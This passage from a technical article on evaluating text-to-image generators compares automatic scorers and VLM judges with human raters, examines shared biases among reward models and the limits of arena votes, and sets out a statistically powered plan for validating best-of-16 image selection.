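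The detector, which resembled the reward used in the RL training, had the opposite problem. It passed 89.7% of the correct RL images but only 78.9% of the correct picks. Much of the difference came from prompts about colour.

The average gap also combines very different results across prompts. In the first check, the RL version led by 37 points in the human votes on the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. On the other 319, best-of-16 led by 2 points, which isn't distinguishable from zero. A test with few position prompts would have shown no advantage for RL.

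Bhatnagar also tried PickScore as the picker, though only the automatic judges rated its choices. A single image from the original generator was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, while PickScore's choice from 16 images was correct for 46.5%. The VLM picker reached 58.8%, and a perfect picker would have reached 75.6%, so PickScore gained about 5 of the 34 percentage points available. PickScore was trained on people's overall preferences, so its picks may have been better in ways this test didn't measure, but it's a poor choice for someone who mainly wants the right objects in the right places.

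### Where VLM judges match human raters

VLM judges are more reliable on some questions than others. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings for 14 image generators and editors on tasks ranging from artworks to screenshots. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rated every image on four criteria. It compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two, then did the same with the VLM in that person's place. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

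| Criterion | A person with other people | The VLM with people |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Coherence of the content | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The VLM agreed with people on prompt relevance about as well as they agreed with one another. It did worse on artifacts, where it was too lenient. Its artifact ratings averaged 0.06 higher than people's on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of a step on the raters' five-point scale. It tended to miss unreadable text, misaligned layouts and faults at the edges of objects.

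The higher correlations for aesthetics and coherence don't mean the VLM is a better judge than people. One person's ratings include personal taste and occasional careless mistakes, whereas a VLM can apply much the same standard throughout. It can therefore correlate well with the average person even if it has a blind spot that no individual rater has.

As with rankings of generators, a wide range of quality raises the correlations. For text-to-image generation, the VLM's correlation with human judgement was between 0.70 and 0.81 for nine of the ten generators, but only 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, the best one. Nearly all of GPT-Image-1's images got high ratings, so there were only small differences to rank, and people also agreed less about them.

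### When several scorers agree

Evaluating images with the same scorer that selected them is a bad test. In an example from *Flash-BoN* (2026), different scorers picked images for the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". ImageReward picked an image with a banana, then scored it far higher than the other scorers' picks.

Researchers therefore often select images with one scorer and report several others. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) does this with eight measures, including HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore. Selecting with a single measure gave the best result on that measure, and selecting with a combination of all eight gave the best average rank. The combination is useful for someone who wants balanced scores, but its average rank is hardly surprising because it selected images using every measure in the test.

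Higher scores on measures not used for selection are better evidence, but shared errors weaken it, just as they limit the benefit of averaging scorers. If three scorers each rank 65% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, they are right about 86% of the time when all three agree. If they always give the same answer on half the pairs, still with 65% accuracy, and their errors are independent on the rest, that figure falls to 70%.

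Kim and Mills (2026) provide data on this kind of overlap in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*. They trained small networks to predict an image's HPSv2 score from the prompt and the initial random noise, before generating the image. For each of 100 prompts, they used a network to select the most promising of 100 noise samples and generated one image from it with SDXL. They then compared that image's scores with those of an ordinary SDXL image.

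With the best network, the HPSv2 score was higher for 58 of the 100 prompts, HPSv3 for 61, PickScore for 56 and ImageReward for 43. All four were higher together for only 16. The margin of error is about 10 prompts either way, so only HPSv3's count is distinguishable from chance. The counts for pairs of scorers are more informative. The last column below shows the overlap expected if the two scorers' verdicts were unrelated, calculated by multiplying their individual rates.

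| Scorers | Both scores higher | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 and HPSv3 | 43 | 35 |
| HPSv2 and PickScore | 41 | 32 |
| HPSv3 and PickScore | 42 | 34 |
| HPSv2 and ImageReward | 30 | 25 |
| HPSv3 and ImageReward | 29 | 26 |
| PickScore and ImageReward | 27 | 24 |

HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore agree with one another more than chance would explain. This could be because some of the new images are better, or because the three scorers share biases. HPSv2 and PickScore start from the same kind of CLIP network, and HPSv3's training data includes pairs from both of their datasets. ImageReward, by contrast, has a different backbone, and its dataset supplied only a small part of HPSv3's training data. Without human votes on these images, we can't use the counts to tell the two explanations apart.

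Kim and Mills conclude that HPSv2 and PickScore are better targets than ImageReward, because raising their scores more often raises other scorers' scores too. But three related scorers can agree and be wrong when a fourth is right. ImageReward was much better than HPSv2 at penalising artifacts in the test by Hong and colleagues, so its disagreement may sometimes be useful. But for the prompt "Four dogs on the street", ImageReward wrongly gave its lowest score to an image with four dogs, and PickScore gave its highest to one with three.

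Agreement between scorers is even less trustworthy after optimisation, because optimisation can exploit biases that several scorers share, as the HPSv2.1 training runs by Shen and colleagues suggest. A different kind of measure is more likely to reveal a problem. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone. The HPSv3 score rose sharply, but the share of prompt details that appeared correctly in the images fell by about 14%. A VLM checked those details, so this result isn't a human judgement either.

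### Limits of live votes

Live votes avoid many of these problems, but the voters may not represent the people who will use the generator. Ban and colleagues don't report who Arena's voters are. Visitors to a site for comparing AI models may well have different tastes from a company's design team or parents choosing a picture book.

They also don't report how long voters look. They removed careless voters from the scorer's training data, so some voters evidently don't give it much thought. If a tenth of the votes were coin tosses, a true win rate of 61% would appear as 60%, which hardly matters. Quick looks do more harm than random votes if they favour one side. Someone who glances at two pictures will notice strong colours and a striking composition but may miss a sixth finger, and more votes of this kind won't correct that bias.

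The prompts also change, because visitors write their own and what they ask for can shift when a new generator becomes popular or a new kind of picture goes viral. The Bradley–Terry model behind the ratings adjusts for the strength of a generator's opponents, but not for changes in the prompts. If the original FLUX.2-dev collected many of its votes earlier than the fine-tuned version, some of the 69 points could come from such changes. Showing both versions' images for the same prompts over the same period would avoid this.

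Circularity also limits this check, because Arena's users supplied the votes that trained the scorer, the prompts that trained the generator, and the votes on the result. Most of the researchers also work at Arena. The new votes are still evidence, because people chose between images that didn't exist when the scorer was trained. They show that Arena's visitors prefer the new images, and Arena's leaderboard is meant to measure those visitors' preferences.

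But this test, like one on held-out votes, can't reveal a bias that the earlier and later voters share, such as a preference for attractive faces. In the simulation by Mannering and colleagues, attractiveness contributed to a lead of 124 Elo points, so a much weaker version of the effect could still be significant compared with a gain of 69 points. The fix is to ask different people, use different prompts, and ask about specific faults as well as overall preference.

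Ban and colleagues tried different prompts. On 791 prompts from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Gemini chose the final version of FLUX.2-dev 60.1% of the time, compared with 66.0% on Arena's prompts. Most of the advantage remained, but the judge was again a VLM.

### A validation plan for best-of-16

Suppose a company wants to use HPSv3 to pick the best of 16 images from a generator released after HPSv3's training data was collected. It needs to know whether its users prefer the picks to unselected images from that generator, and whether the difference justifies making 16 images instead of one.

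The company could begin with 400 random pairs, each with two images from the new generator for the same prompt. One person chooses the better image in each pair, and the company compares these choices with HPSv3's ranking to measure its accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. A second person should judge 100 of the pairs, because low accuracy may simply mean that people disagree about such similar images. The prompts should come from the company's users, or people like them, not from a collection used to train the scorer.

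The main test then compares the scorer's picks with random ones. For each new prompt, the generator makes 16 images. The scorer picks one, and the company draws another at random from the remaining 15. A voter sees the prompt and both images at full size, in random order, without being told which is which. Comparing the pick with the lowest-scoring image instead would make almost any scorer look useful.

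A win rate of 55% is a realistic target. The rough estimate given earlier for HPSv3 was 56% accuracy on pairs from the same generator. Under the normal model used for best-of-n, a scorer with that accuracy picks an image that is better than a random one of the others about 60% of the time. Voters make mistakes too. If each one chooses the better image with a probability of 77%, as the agreement in ImageReward's data suggests, the pick wins

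$$0.60 \times 0.77 + 0.40 \times 0.23 \approx 55\%$$

of the votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the company needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 783$$

votes. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| True win rate | Votes for an 80% chance of detection | Votes for a 90% chance |
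|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,904 | 6,563 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |

The 783 votes exclude ties, so if voters call a fifth of the pairs a tie, the company needs about 980 pairs. Each vote should also come from a different prompt. Three votes on each of 261 pairs add up to 783, but they carry less information because people tend to agree about the same pair.

Small tests can easily mislead. Bhatnagar's original plan included a human comparison on only 80 prompts, which put best-of-16 1.3 points behind the RL version. The margin of error was 7 to 8 points either way, so this test couldn't have detected the gap of about 6 points that the larger checks found. Bhatnagar did choose the main automatic test and set its rules before generating any test images. The company should do the same with its human test, so that it can't keep collecting votes until the result looks good.

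After choosing an image, voters should also say which one follows the prompt better and whether either has an obvious fault. A pick that wins 56% of the votes overall but loses on prompt following may suit a wallpaper app but be useless for product illustrations. If the pick wins 400 of 783 votes, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 55%, so a large benefit is unlikely. The company would probably do better to let users choose from two or three images.

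A good result for best-of-16 doesn't show that RL fine-tuning on the same scorer will also work. During training, the company could pause at five planned checkpoints and collect about 200 votes at each, comparing the tuned generator's images with the original's on the same prompts. With 200 votes, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to a 40% win rate, but a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. If the score keeps rising while the win rate falls, training should stop.

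The company then picks the most promising checkpoint and tests it with at least 783 votes on new prompts. Reusing the votes it based that choice on would exaggerate the win rate.
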